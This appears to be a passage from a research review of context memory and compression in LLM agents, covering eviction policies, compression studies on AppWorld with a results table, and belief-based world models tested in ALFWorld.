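An agent may fail to keep the information it needs even when its memory is large enough. In the addition task, later steps could require any of the last 16 results. A memory that always kept those 16 results scored 93.4%. A memory of the same size that discarded the least recently used result scored 41.0%, because it could keep an expired result that the agent had used recently and discard a newer one that the agent hadn't used yet. Restoring the missing results raised the score to 93.4%, while adding irrelevant ones raised it only to 44.4%.

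Keeping the right information doesn't guarantee that the model can use it. With the same rule for discarding results, storing the remaining ones as labelled entries instead of free text raised accuracy by 26 to 33 percentage points in all four models. Formats that hold the same information are equivalent under the information bottleneck, but designers need to consider the format when the reader is a language model.

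Real software work usually lacks the exact answers and known dependencies of these tasks, so Mehrotra and colleagues used logs to estimate how much earlier information an agent would use later. In 3,592 runs of OpenHands, a programming agent, runs in which this amount peaked higher failed more often. After adjustment for run length and task difficulty, doubling the peak was associated with only a 1.6% increase in the odds of failure (95% confidence interval, −0.8% to 4.1%).

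Peak demand didn't predict failure in these runs, but that isn't strong evidence against EIR, because the estimate measures, in tokens, what an agent used rather than what every correct solution requires. Adjusting for length may also hide part of the effect, since an agent that forgets something may take extra steps to find it again. In a separate set of 4,987 runs, the rate at which agents reread files relevant to the solution fell more steeply with distance in failed runs than in successful ones. This fits the idea that agents lose track of older information, but it doesn't establish the cause.

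### Instability after compression

AppWorld makes it possible to separate forgetting from permanent loss, because its simulated apps keep their data and an agent can ask for most facts again. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, found that compression still did harm there. They restored 590 points where a compressor had acted and compared how the agent continued from the context before compression and from the context after it. With the compressed context, the agent attempted more actions that the environment blocked, about 0.11 more at the first step, and repeated more of its earlier calls.

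They also used total variation distance to measure how far the agent's choice of next action departed from its choice with the full history. The distance was 0.149 when the agent had an old summary plus the latest steps word for word, 0.233 when the compressor had merged those steps into the summary, and 0.289 when they were missing. Merging the steps into the summary thus gave only 40% of the benefit of keeping them word for word. Summaries also made agents less likely to stop at the end of a task. At the tightest limit, 2,000 tokens, agents at the last step ended the task 45% of the time with a summary, 67% with the full history, and 77% with only the latest steps.

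An agent apparently needs to keep its place in the task as well as the facts it has found. Min and colleagues suggest that a summary can turn an ordered series of actions into a list of facts and plans, from which the agent can't tell what it has just done. They acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate missing information from information the model has but fails to use. Either way, it seems sensible to keep the latest steps verbatim. But recent steps alone aren't enough. In full runs at the 2,000-token limit, agents succeeded in 73% of cases with summaries and 42% with only recent steps.

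Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, found that compression makes agents less reliable at tasks they can still solve. As they tightened the compression limit, the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts fell much faster than the share it solved at least once.

To find out which compressions do the damage, they restored the state at 197 compressions and continued the task nine times from each context, with no further compression. The drop in average reward from the full context to the summary is a measure of regret. These drops account for the whole effect of compression. Between compressions, the expected reward from continuing uncompressed doesn't change on average, because the agent acts just as it would if nobody ever compressed its history again. Therefore

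reward without compression − reward with compression = average total of the drops.

Most of the 197 compressions did little harm. Although 151 made the rest of the task longer, only 12 added more than five steps, and only 11 lowered the chance of success by more than 0.5. Among 67 compressions in failed runs, 43 left the chance of success unchanged. Small drops in the success rate are hard to interpret, since two sets of nine attempts with the same true success rate can easily differ by 0.2. Large drops are more convincing, and they suggest that a compressor's average quality matters less than whether it avoids a few serious omissions.

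Both studies improved the compressor's instructions using comparisons at single compressions, and both retested ACON. The table gives success rates on AppWorld with newer models.

| Method | GPT-5.6 Luna | MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 84.1% | 85.7% |
| Keep only the latest steps | 53.2% | 63.7% |
| General instruction to summarise | 78.6% | 71.4% |
| ACON, first stage | 81.2% | 62.5% |
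| ACON, both stages | 77.0% | 62.2% |
| Instructions learned from single compressions | 84.7% | 77.1% |

ACON's advantage over a general instruction was small with GPT-5.6 Luna and disappeared with MiniMax-M3. The second result may not be a fair test of ACON, because the study seems to have reused guidelines from the original work instead of learning new ones for MiniMax-M3. The general instruction was also more detailed than the one Kang and colleagues used.

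Among the compressed agents, those using instructions learned from single compressions did best in both studies. They matched the uncompressed agent with GPT-5.6 Luna but fell well short of it with MiniMax-M3. They also didn't always save computation. Including the compressor's tokens, the compressed GPT-5.6 Luna agent used about as many tokens as the uncompressed one on AppWorld, 15–19% fewer on OfficeBench and about 12% more in a customer-service test.

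### Remembering facts or keeping a belief

All these compressors select or summarise what the agent has seen. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it helps to give the agent a belief about what it hasn't seen. In ALFWorld, a text game, the agent has to find household objects that may be in any of several cupboards, drawers and appliances. One version could consult a store of facts about what it had observed. If it hadn't found an egg, a query about eggs returned only that it hadn't seen one. Another could also get a list of the places where the egg might still be, with probabilities.

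Each failed search updates the belief in the usual way, ruling out one place and making the rest more likely. Agents using the smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, consistently did better with a belief than with facts alone, both in ALFWorld and in a game of science experiments. A more capable model, Sonnet 4.6, could nearly solve these two games unaided and gained only a little from beliefs, but it improved substantially in a navigation game that was harder for it.

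The comparison doesn't show that the second agent remembered more. A record of the places already searched, together with the rule for where eggs can start, determines the belief exactly. Kumar and colleagues built that rule into the belief by hand but left it out of the store of facts. In one task, where the egg was in the garbage can, Sonnet without a belief used up its moves, partly by searching places where the game never puts eggs. The agent with a belief received a list that excluded those places. Part of the benefit therefore came from knowledge of the game, and part may have come from having the belief updated for the agent. Adding the same list of possible starting places to the store of facts would have helped to separate these two effects.

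In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues made some starting places much more likely than others and compared agents that received the remaining places with and without their probabilities. Both groups reached similar success rates by the end, but the agents with probabilities took fewer steps to reach them. Under this distribution, an agent with five places left to search would open about two on average if it started with the most likely, compared with three if it searched in random order.

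The agents in these experiments used the belief alongside their history, so the experiments didn't test whether it could replace that history. It could be a compact replacement, since a single line listing the places left to search can replace a dozen failed searches. FOCUS can't write such a line, because it has to keep or drop each search as a whole. A compressor that rewrites the history could, but it would need the object's possible starting locations. Kumar and colleagues leave open how an agent would learn these outside a game whose rules its designer knows.
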